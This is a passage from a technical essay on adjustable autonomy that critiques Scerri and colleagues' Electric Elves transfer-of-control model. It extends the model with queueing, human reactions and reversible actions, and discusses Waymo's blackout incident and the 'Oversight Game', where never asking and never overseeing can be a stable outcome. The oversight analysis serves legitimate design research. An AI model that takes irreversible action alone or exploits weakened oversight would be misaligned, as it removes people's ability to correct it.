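The comparison also ignores postponements, which were a large part of what Friday did. In four of the six cases, it delayed the meeting twice before asking its user anything. These included both large meetings for which the user was elsewhere, where even one postponement would lower utility by the model's figures. Scerri and colleagues explain that the MDP postpones to reduce uncertainty about the user, which the abstract model doesn't represent. That may be a good reason to postpone, but the model still failed to predict the action that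 colleagues would have noticed most. Habitual early postponement may also help explain why so many meetings were delayed.

Even a close match between the model and the MDP would be weak evidence about real meetings, because the designers built the MDP from the same estimates of quality, reply time and delay that they put into the model. The comparison mainly tests whether they translated one into the other correctly. If they had overestimated the harm of keeping people waiting, for example, both would have been wrong in the same way.

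The column for H suggests that they did overestimate it. Leaving the decision with a user who is away from the department has a utility of −2 × 10¹⁷, while Friday's own decision is worth about 15. The first figure is far more harm than any meeting could do, and it comes from letting an exponential wait cost grow for too long. The prediction that Friday should never use H depends on figures like these.

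Scerri and colleagues also report how many actions Friday took for each meeting during the deployment. The number varied, and they take this as evidence that Friday followed different strategies at different times, but a single strategy can also produce varying counts. Under HDA, for example, Friday takes one action if the user replies at once, two if she replies after the postponement, and three if she never replies.

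### Replacing the planner with three lines of code

The model had a more practical success with the auctions for speaking slots. An agent needs different strategies only when the response rate, the qualities or the wait cost change from one decision to the next. These hardly changed for the weekly research meeting, because the meetings were alike and individual differences in bidding roughly cancelled out across the group. The model therefore implied that one strategy was enough for every auction and that the auctioneer agent didn't need an MDP.

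The group held seven auctions, each with four to nine bids from the nine people who could take part. Each bid indicated whether the person was capable of giving the talk and whether they were willing. The agent chose the speaker in five auctions, and a human chose in the other two because of exceptional circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. One speaker the agent chose had bid as willing but not capable. Scerri and colleagues present this choice as flexibility, but it could equally have been a mistake, and they don't report how the talk went.

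To test the simpler approach, the researchers replaced the general MDP code with three lines that implemented HA, in which the human team leader (H) has control first and the agent (A) then takes over by closing the auction and picking a speaker. They ran both versions on logs from three auctions. The three lines used the number of bids to estimate the quality of the agent's decision. More bids mean a smaller gap in quality between the leader's decision and the agent's, so the agent should stop waiting sooner and leave the speaker more time to prepare.

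| Auction | Bids | Time left when the MDP closed it | Time left when HA closed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | 9 | 25% | 26% |
| 27 July | 7 | 14% | 20% |
| 3 August | 8 | 29% | 23% |

In a four-day auction, a gap of six percentage points is just under six hours. That hardly matters for a talk, so the designers could reasonably use the shorter program. But three auctions are too few to show that HA responds to bids correctly. Its closing times differ from the MDP's by 4.3 percentage points on average, while a rule that ignored the bids and always closed the auction with 23% of the time left would have differed by 5.7. Scerri and colleagues attribute the remaining difference between HA and the MDP to the MDP reacting more strongly to incoming bids.

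(The paper dates these auctions to 2000 in one table and 2001 in another, with the same days and numbers of bids. The correct year is almost certainly 2000. Chalupsky and colleagues report that the system had been running since 1 June 2000, and the auctions belong to that seven-month deployment.)

### Random groups of decision makers

The Electric Elves might have been an unusual case, so Scerri and colleagues also tested the model on random configurations of 3 to 25 parties. Each party had a random decision quality and a random, constant response rate. One party was always an agent that could decide instantly but made worse decisions than any of the others. The length of a postponement and the penalty for it were also random, and the penalty for waiting grew exponentially at a rate that varied between configurations.

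In 70% of cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once. When costs grew very slowly, the best strategy was usually to hand the decision to the best decision maker and leave it there. When costs grew quickly, it was usually best to give that decision maker a brief chance and then let the agent decide. Strategies varied most when costs grew at rates between these extremes. They often included several transfers and postponements, but rarely had as many as eight actions.

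Adding a colleague to the running example shows why the middle of the range produces longer strategies. Suppose the colleague's decision quality is 8, between the agent's 4 and the human's 10, and the colleague replies in two minutes on average. The agent should ask the human first, turn to the colleague after 6.7 minutes, and decide for itself at 19.6 minutes. This plan is worth 8.14, compared with 7.67 for asking only the colleague before taking over and 7.10 for asking only the human.

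At each moment, control should go to the party with the highest product of response rate and improvement. The improvement is how much better that party's answer would be than carrying on with the plan. At the start, delay does so little harm that carrying on is worth more than the colleague's 8, so a quick answer from the colleague would be a loss. Later, the agent needs an answer soon, and the colleague is the better choice. Later still, even a two-minute wait does too much harm.

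The same example shows this pattern both when costs grow quickly and when they grow slowly. If their growth rate ω is above about 0.32 instead of 0.2, the agent should skip the human and start with the colleague. If ω is 0.02, the agent should turn to the colleague only after more than five hours. The human will almost certainly have replied by then, so in practice the plan has one step.

The 70% figure depends on the mix of costs, qualities and response rates that the researchers sampled for the simulation, and on the exponential wait cost. If the wait cost rose in a straight line instead, with no deadline and everything else unchanged, the agent would face the same choice after an hour of silence as at the start, so the best party to ask first would remain the best. A single transfer would then be optimal in every case, and the 70% would fall to zero. The experiment therefore shows that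 long strategies are common when each extra hour of delay does more harm than the last, but not how often this is true of real decisions.

### Why requests peak at middling costs

In the remaining experiments, Scerri and colleagues varied the weights in Friday's reward function to see how the plan changed. For each setting, they solved the meeting MDP and counted how many of its 2,800 states led Friday to ask the user, delay the meeting, or announce that the user would or wouldn't attend.

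Raising the penalty for changing a meeting first increased and then reduced the number of states in which Friday asked its user. A question is useful only if the answer might change what the agent does, so a more serious decision doesn't always justify more consultation.

Suppose Friday estimates a 50% chance that its user will be late for a meeting. Delaying the meeting reduces utility by k, and starting on time when she is late reduces it by 10. If Friday decides alone, it should delay when k is below 5. If the user could tell it immediately whether she will be late, Friday would delay only when necessary.

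| Penalty for delaying, k | Expected loss deciding alone | Expected loss with the answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Friday can safely delay the meeting without asking when a delay does little harm, and can safely leave the meeting alone when a delay is almost as bad as the user being late. The user's answer is most useful when k is 5, where the two options have equal expected utility. If asking lowers utility by 1, Friday should ask only when k is between 2 and 8. This range depends on the chance of lateness, which varies between states, so the number of states in which Friday asks rises and falls more gradually as k changes.

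The number of requests also rose and then fell as the researchers increased the value of the attendees' time, but for a different reason. In the example, if k stays at 5 and a late user causes a loss of L instead of 10, the answer has no value until L exceeds 5. Its value then rises to 2.5 when L is 10 and stays there, because above 10 Friday would delay the meeting every time without an answer. But the attendees may also be waiting while Friday waits for the answer. If that wait causes a loss of a tenth of L, asking is worthwhile only when L is between 6.25 and 25. Above 25, the answer would still help, but the loss from waiting would be greater than the benefit.

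A designer therefore has to allow for the possibility that raising the stakes will make an agent consult people less. Scerri and colleagues were apparently the first to report this effect. Their counts don't measure how often users would be interrupted, because they weight every state equally, no matter how often it occurs.

The experiments also varied how long the user took to respond. Friday asked in fewer states as replies became slower or contacting the user carried a larger penalty. The number of requests dropped sharply around a certain average reply time and changed little on either side. The gap in decision quality between Friday and the user was usually similar across states, so asking stopped being worthwhile in many states at about the same reply time.

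Changing the value of holding the meeting without the user had more erratic effects, because it altered both the reward for each announcement and the quality of Friday's decisions. For all three weights, small changes from the values that the Elves actually used made little difference to the plan, which is reassuring about small errors in a single weight. However, the researchers varied the weights one at a time, so the experiments did not test several errors at once. Small changes can also make little difference when the chosen values are wrong.

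### Other people's systems

No one outside the group seems to have tested the model later. The emergency-response planner that Schurr and colleagues built also came from Tambe's group, and they tested it on a simulated human. Scerri and colleagues did apply their model to two systems that other researchers had designed.

With no wait cost, the model makes the same choice between acting and asking as Horvitz's thresholds for LookOut, his calendar assistant. (In the text, the agent decides alone when its decision quality is low, which must be a slip for "high".) As wait costs grow, the model's choice changes, which Horvitz's equations don't allow for. The comparison shows that the model includes Horvitz's rule as a special case, but it doesn't test the model against data.

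The other comparison was with a remote-controlled robot. *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* (Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues, 2001) described ways to let one operator handle several robots. While the operator attends to one robot, the others go unattended, which the paper calls neglect. A robot steered by joystick can be very effective but fails quickly if neglected. A fully autonomous robot achieves less but doesn't depend on the operator. The paper also describes two intermediate designs, a robot that follows waypoints set by the operator and one that chooses its own route towards a region of interest.

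Goodrich and colleagues treat neglect as equivalent to a communication delay, so neglect corresponds to a slow response rate in the model. Scerri and colleagues represented the autonomous robot as A and the joystick robot as H. They also represented the waypoint robot as H, but with a lower decision quality and a wait cost that grows more slowly. They represented the robot that chooses its own route as HDH, with the route-finding as a postponement. They plotted the four utilities against the response rate, found that the curves had the same general shape as those for the robots, and concluded that the theory had predicted the experimental results.

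But the robot curves in *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* are sketches, not measurements. The paper describes the vertical axis as subjective effectiveness and the first neglect experiment as still being planned. In that experiment, a person would steer a robot around the top floor of a building while repeatedly subtracting seven from 3,653. Scerri and colleagues may have used a different version that included data. If not, they matched their theory to another group's expectations. The robot researchers, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, later developed the idea in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005) as a way to work out how operators can use the time a more autonomous robot leaves them.

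Even real measurements with the same shape would only weakly support the model, because almost any model in which delay does harm would predict that neglect harms a robot that needs constant instructions more than one that needs none. The waypoint robot's quality and wait cost were also free choices. The postponement only loosely describes a robot that finds its own route, because in the model it sets the clock back once by a fixed amount, whereas a robot that can choose its own waypoints continues to need less help.

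## What if the human has other requests, reacts to the agent, or can reverse its action?

In the takeover condition, h·g = W′, the human's response rate h is fixed. In practice, how fast she answers depends on how many other questions are waiting for her and on what she expects the agent to do if she doesn't answer. The quality gap g also depends on the assumption that the agent's decision is final.

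### One human, many requests

Scerri and colleagues concede that their model leaves out the effect of other requests, which can be estimated with a simple queue. Suppose requests reach one human at random moments, at an average of λ per minute, and she deals with them in order. The time she spends on each is exponentially distributed with a mean of five minutes, so she can finish μ = 0.2 a minute. A standard result in queueing theory is that the wait for a reply is then also exponential, with response rate μ − λ. At six requests an hour, λ is 0.1, so the response rate is also 0.1 and the average wait is ten minutes. The human in the running example, who takes ten minutes to reply, could therefore be someone who needs five minutes per question and is busy half the time.

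Each agent in the table takes over at the best time for the response rate it faces, but its question stays in the queue, like an unanswered email. The gain is the improvement over deciding at once.

| Requests per hour | Average reply time (minutes) | Takeover time (minutes) | Gain per request | Total gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 4.48 | 13.4 |
| 6 | 10 | 13.5 | 3.30 | 19.8 |
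| 9 | 20 | 10.1 | 1.43 | 12.9 |
| 11 | 60 | 4.6 | 0.15 | 1.7 |

The total peaks at about six requests an hour. At that load, one more request gains its sender 3.30 but delays the others, which together lose 3.05. An agent that considers only its own decision ignores that loss and keeps asking until the average reply takes 150 minutes, the limit found earlier. This happens at 11.6 requests an hour, when the human is working almost without a break and no agent gains from asking her.

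If G(ρ) is the gain per request at response rate ρ, the agents together gain λ·G(μ − λ) per minute. An extra request increases this only if

G(ρ) > λ·G′(ρ),

where G′ is the slope of G. The right side is the harm to everyone else's requests, and a designer could charge it to each agent as a fee for asking.

Agents can also withdraw their questions when they take over, so that the human never works on one that no longer matters. At six requests an hour, this raises the chance of an answer within 13.5 minutes from 74% to 85%, and the utility from 7.10 to 8.01. But it also gives each agent a reason to wait too long. By the time an agent is about to give up, every agent that asked earlier has either had an answer or given up, so it is at the front of the queue and its response rate is 0.2. At that rate, it should wait until 17.0 minutes. If every agent waits that long, each gets a utility of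 only 7.81. The best shared takeover time is 12.9 minutes, which an agent can't find from its own response rate alone.

Other agents can also change W′. Scerri and colleagues point out that an agent about to take back a decision might keep waiting if it knows another agent will wait anyway. If a colleague's Friday is already delaying the same meeting, a second delay does no further harm while the first lasts.

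Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004), in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, applied transfer-of-control strategies to a large number of unmanned aircraft and a small number of humans. They put each strategy inside a mobile agent, a program that moves around the group and either gets a human's input or makes the decision itself. They also represented each coordination task as a separate role, so that the program could identify which tasks might benefit from a human's attention. They describe their results as initial. Moving a question from a busy operator to a free one evens out the load but doesn't increase the operators' total time. Two operators like the one above can answer at most 24 questions an hour, so the agents in a large fleet still have to choose which questions to ask.

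### When everyone asks at once

On 20 December 2025 a power failure knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its self-driving taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests spiked, creating a backlog, and slow replies added to the congestion in some places. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that taxis froze and caused traffic jams.

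In the running example, the response rate and the wait cost are independent. Here, one event lowered the response rate and raised the wait cost, because a stopped car does the most harm when the streets are already full. The value of a reply also depended on the other replies. According to a comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some taxis were blocking others, so the operators might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if remote assistance handles each car independently.

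Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that Waymo responded by updating its software to let the cars cross such junctions "more decisively". Asking less often shortens the queue, but it helps only if the cars' own judgement is good enough.

Another possibility is to tell each agent its place in the queue. With the running example's costs and qualities and the same human, who needs five minutes per question, the agent at the front should wait up to 17.0 minutes, for a utility of 8.92. The second should wait up to 15.6 minutes, for 7.11, and the third up to 13.5, for 4.91. Agents from fourth place back should decide at once, for 3.80. These figures assume that nobody ahead withdraws. An agent that knows only the average reply time can't adjust its wait to its place in the queue, and in a sudden rush that average will be badly out of date.

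### When the human knows the takeover time

The Electric Elves users who began coming early to meetings were adapting to Friday's policy. A human who knows that the agent will act at time T can also adapt by answering sooner or leaving the decision to the agent.

Suppose an answer costs her an effort c, and she counts a share s of the team's gains and losses as her own, since her colleagues do most of the waiting. If she answers at time t, she gets s·(Q_H − W(t)) − c. If she leaves the decision to the agent, she gets s·(Q_A − W(T)). Answering is therefore worth her while if

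s·[g + W(T) − W(t)] > c.

The bracket shrinks towards g as T approaches. If the effort of answering, c, is less than her share of the quality gap, s·g, she is willing to answer until T, and knowing T makes no difference. If c is greater than s·g, knowing T lowers her response rate, because she stops trying some time before T when the agent will soon end the delay anyway. Without a known takeover time, the growing wait cost would eventually have made her answer.

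Suppose s is 1/4, c is 2, and the other numbers are the same as in the running example. Her share of the gap is only 1.5, so she tries to answer only while W(T) − W(t) is above 2. If the agent takes over at 13.5 minutes, when the wait cost is 3.0, she stops trying at 8.0 minutes, when the wait cost reaches 1.0. The strategy's utility falls from 7.10 to 5.73.

An agent that notices this has no reason to wait between 8.0 and 13.5 minutes, so it takes over at 8.0. But by then the wait cost has risen by only 0.8, so she no longer has enough reason to answer. The agent should then decide at once, at a cost of 3.80. The plan to wait fails in this way whenever c is above s·g and the agent can change its mind. She will stop trying just before the latest time at which the agent might still be waiting, whatever that time is, so the agent would have done better to act sooner.

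An agent that can commit itself does much better. If she believes it will wait until 17.0 minutes whatever happens, she keeps trying until 15.0, and the utility is 6.62, or 5.07 after subtracting her effort. The agent then has to wait the last two minutes even though no answer will come, or she won't believe it next time. Fixing the takeover time in advance gave no advantage over reconsidering every minute when the human didn't react, but here the difference is 2.82.

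A takeover time can also make people answer sooner. Suppose the human cares about the decision but not about her colleagues' time, and she is busy for the next 20 minutes. She loses 2 if she interrupts her work to answer, and nothing if she answers afterwards. With no takeover time, she answers after 20 minutes, and the team gets 10 − 10.92 = −0.92. If she knows that the agent will take over at 13.5 minutes, she answers immediately, because she would rather lose 2 than the 6 by which her decision is better than the agent's. The team then gets 9.80.

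So a designer needs to know why people are slow before deciding whether to announce a takeover time. Reply times recorded under a five-minute limit may be a poor guide to how the same people will behave under a 20-minute limit.

### The overseer as a player

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, also treat the human as a player who makes choices, but their model has no reply times. At each step the AI either acts alone ("play") or asks, and at the same moment the human either trusts it or oversees it. She can replace the AI's action or shut the AI down only if it asks and she oversees in the same step. The game extends the off-switch game from a single decision to a long series.

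Overman and Bayati's main theorem is that if the AI benefits from switching from asking to playing in some situation, the switch can't harm the human. This requires two assumptions. The game must be a *Markov potential game*, in which a single function gives how much each player gains or loses by changing its own policy. And the part of the human's value that lies outside this function must not fall when the AI asks less. A designer can satisfy both assumptions by giving the two players the same reward, but Overman and Bayati say the result is then straightforward, since anything that benefits one player benefits the other.

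The human in the previous example puts in all of the effort and counts only a quarter of the benefit, so she doesn't share the agent's reward. A weaker guarantee covers such cases. If each player's reward differs from a common one by at most κ per step, a switch to playing that benefits the agent lowers the human's total discounted reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the per-step discount factor. With γ at 0.99, the bound is 400κ, which is too loose to be very reassuring.

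A second theorem covers a shared reward with penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. If any safe pair of policies exists, the one with the least oversight is stable, meaning that neither player can improve on it alone while keeping things safe. Never asking and never overseeing is also stable, however large the penalty for unsafe actions. If only the AI changes and starts to ask, a human who always trusts it won't correct anything, and if only the human changes and starts to oversee, she can't correct an AI that never asks, so either change alone just adds a penalty. The learning method used is generally guaranteed only to reach some stable pair, which could be this one.

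The experiments avoided that outcome. In a grid world, an AI had learned an efficient route before the experimenters put lava across it, and the human could correct the AI only by choosing a random safe move. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, with both players intervening on 28.2% of steps. The players began by intervening about half the time, which probably helped them learn that asking and overseeing work together.

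The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant gets vague instructions, such as to place a first trade without being told the amount. After training, the assistant asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. The "human" was a second language model, trained alongside the assistant on the same reward. It had no other work and no reason to leave the decision to the assistant, so the result is weak evidence about people who have both.

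### Acting first and letting the human correct it

Scerri and colleagues suggest, as future work, that an agent could make a reversible decision and let the user undo it. Suppose the agent acts at once and the human later substitutes her own decision. The waiting ends immediately, with a wait cost of 0.20. If she always replies, the interim decision does no harm, and every correction costs k, then the plan is worth

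10 − 0.20 − k = 9.8 − k.

Waiting until 13.5 minutes is worth 7.10, so acting first is better when k is below 2.70. That threshold assumes every reply is a correction. If k applies only when she changes the decision, which she does 30% of the time, the expected loss is 0.3k and acting first is better when k is below about 9.

The agent can also wait for a while and then act provisionally. Let L be the expected loss from acting before the human answers, compared with having her answer at that moment. Acting at T is then worth Q_H − L − W(T), and the takeover condition becomes

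h(T)·L = W′(T).

L replaces the quality gap g. It equals g for a final decision and is much smaller for one that the human can easily correct. When L is 2.70, acting at once and waiting to make a final decision are both worth 7.10, but waiting 9.5 minutes and then acting provisionally is worth 8.12. When L is below 0.4, the agent should act at once.

Many actions can be reversed only for a limited time. A cancelled meeting is easy to reinstate until people have made other plans. If a correction carries no penalty but the human must reply within a certain time of the action, L is 6 times the chance that she replies too late.

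| Time in which the human can undo the action | Expected loss L | Best time to act (minutes) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 13.5 | 7.10 |
| 10 minutes | 2.21 | 8.5 | 8.32 |
| 20 minutes | 0.81 | 3.5 | 9.06 |
| 30 minutes | 0.30 | 0 | 9.50 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 9.80 |

Being able to undo the action for even ten minutes is worth 1.22. But the table assumes a wrong decision does no harm until she corrects it. If it does harm at a rate of d per minute, L rises by 3d, given a 30% chance of being wrong and an average reply time of ten minutes. When d is 0.9, L rises by 2.70, as much as it would with a correction cost of 2.70 on every reply.

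A human who reacts to the agent may also fail to check its decision. Once the agent has acted, the wait cost stops growing, and her only reason to check is her share of the quality gap. If she counts a quarter of the gap, her average gain from correcting the agent is 1.5, less than the 2 she gives up to do it. So she never checks, and acting first is worth only 3.80, however easy the decision is to undo.

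### Decisions with no takeover time

If nobody can undo the action, L equals g again, and g may be very large. If the agent's action in the running example carried an extra 1% chance of a permanent loss of 10,000, its decision quality would drop from 4 to −96, and the gap would grow from 6 to 106. Under the formula for T*, the agent would still take over, at 27.9 minutes, because an exponential wait cost eventually exceeds any fixed harm.

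That would be correct if delay could do unlimited damage. But if the wait cost stops growing after 30 minutes, it never exceeds 80.7. If an unmade decision is itself worth 0, never deciding is worth −80.7, while acting at once is worth −96.2 and acting later is worth even less. The agent should therefore never take over, even if the human never answers.

More generally, let W_max be the most that delay can ever cost. An agent should have no takeover time if

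−Q_A > W_max − W(0).

This holds for every pattern of reply times because it compares acting with the worst case of waiting. If the human is certain to reply eventually, the weaker condition g > W_max − W(0) is enough.

The calculation depends on a probability that the agent can hardly know. If the agent puts the chance of permanent loss at 0.5% instead of 1%, its estimated quality is −46, the first condition fails, and a long enough silence could lead it to act. Language models overrate themselves by far more than half a percentage point. For actions of this kind, a constraint that forbids the agent from acting alone, like those the Elves' users could impose, is safer than a takeover time based on the agent's own estimate. The constraint does have a drawback if the designer has underestimated the harm from delay.

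Waiting isn't always safe, either. A taxi stopped at a dark junction blocks the road until its question is answered. Smart Cities Dive reports that during the blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. An agent can have a takeover time for a reversible step like parking even if it has none for the decision whether to cross. Parking is closer to a postponement (D) than to A because the car still hasn't decided whether to cross, but it no longer holds up the traffic behind it.
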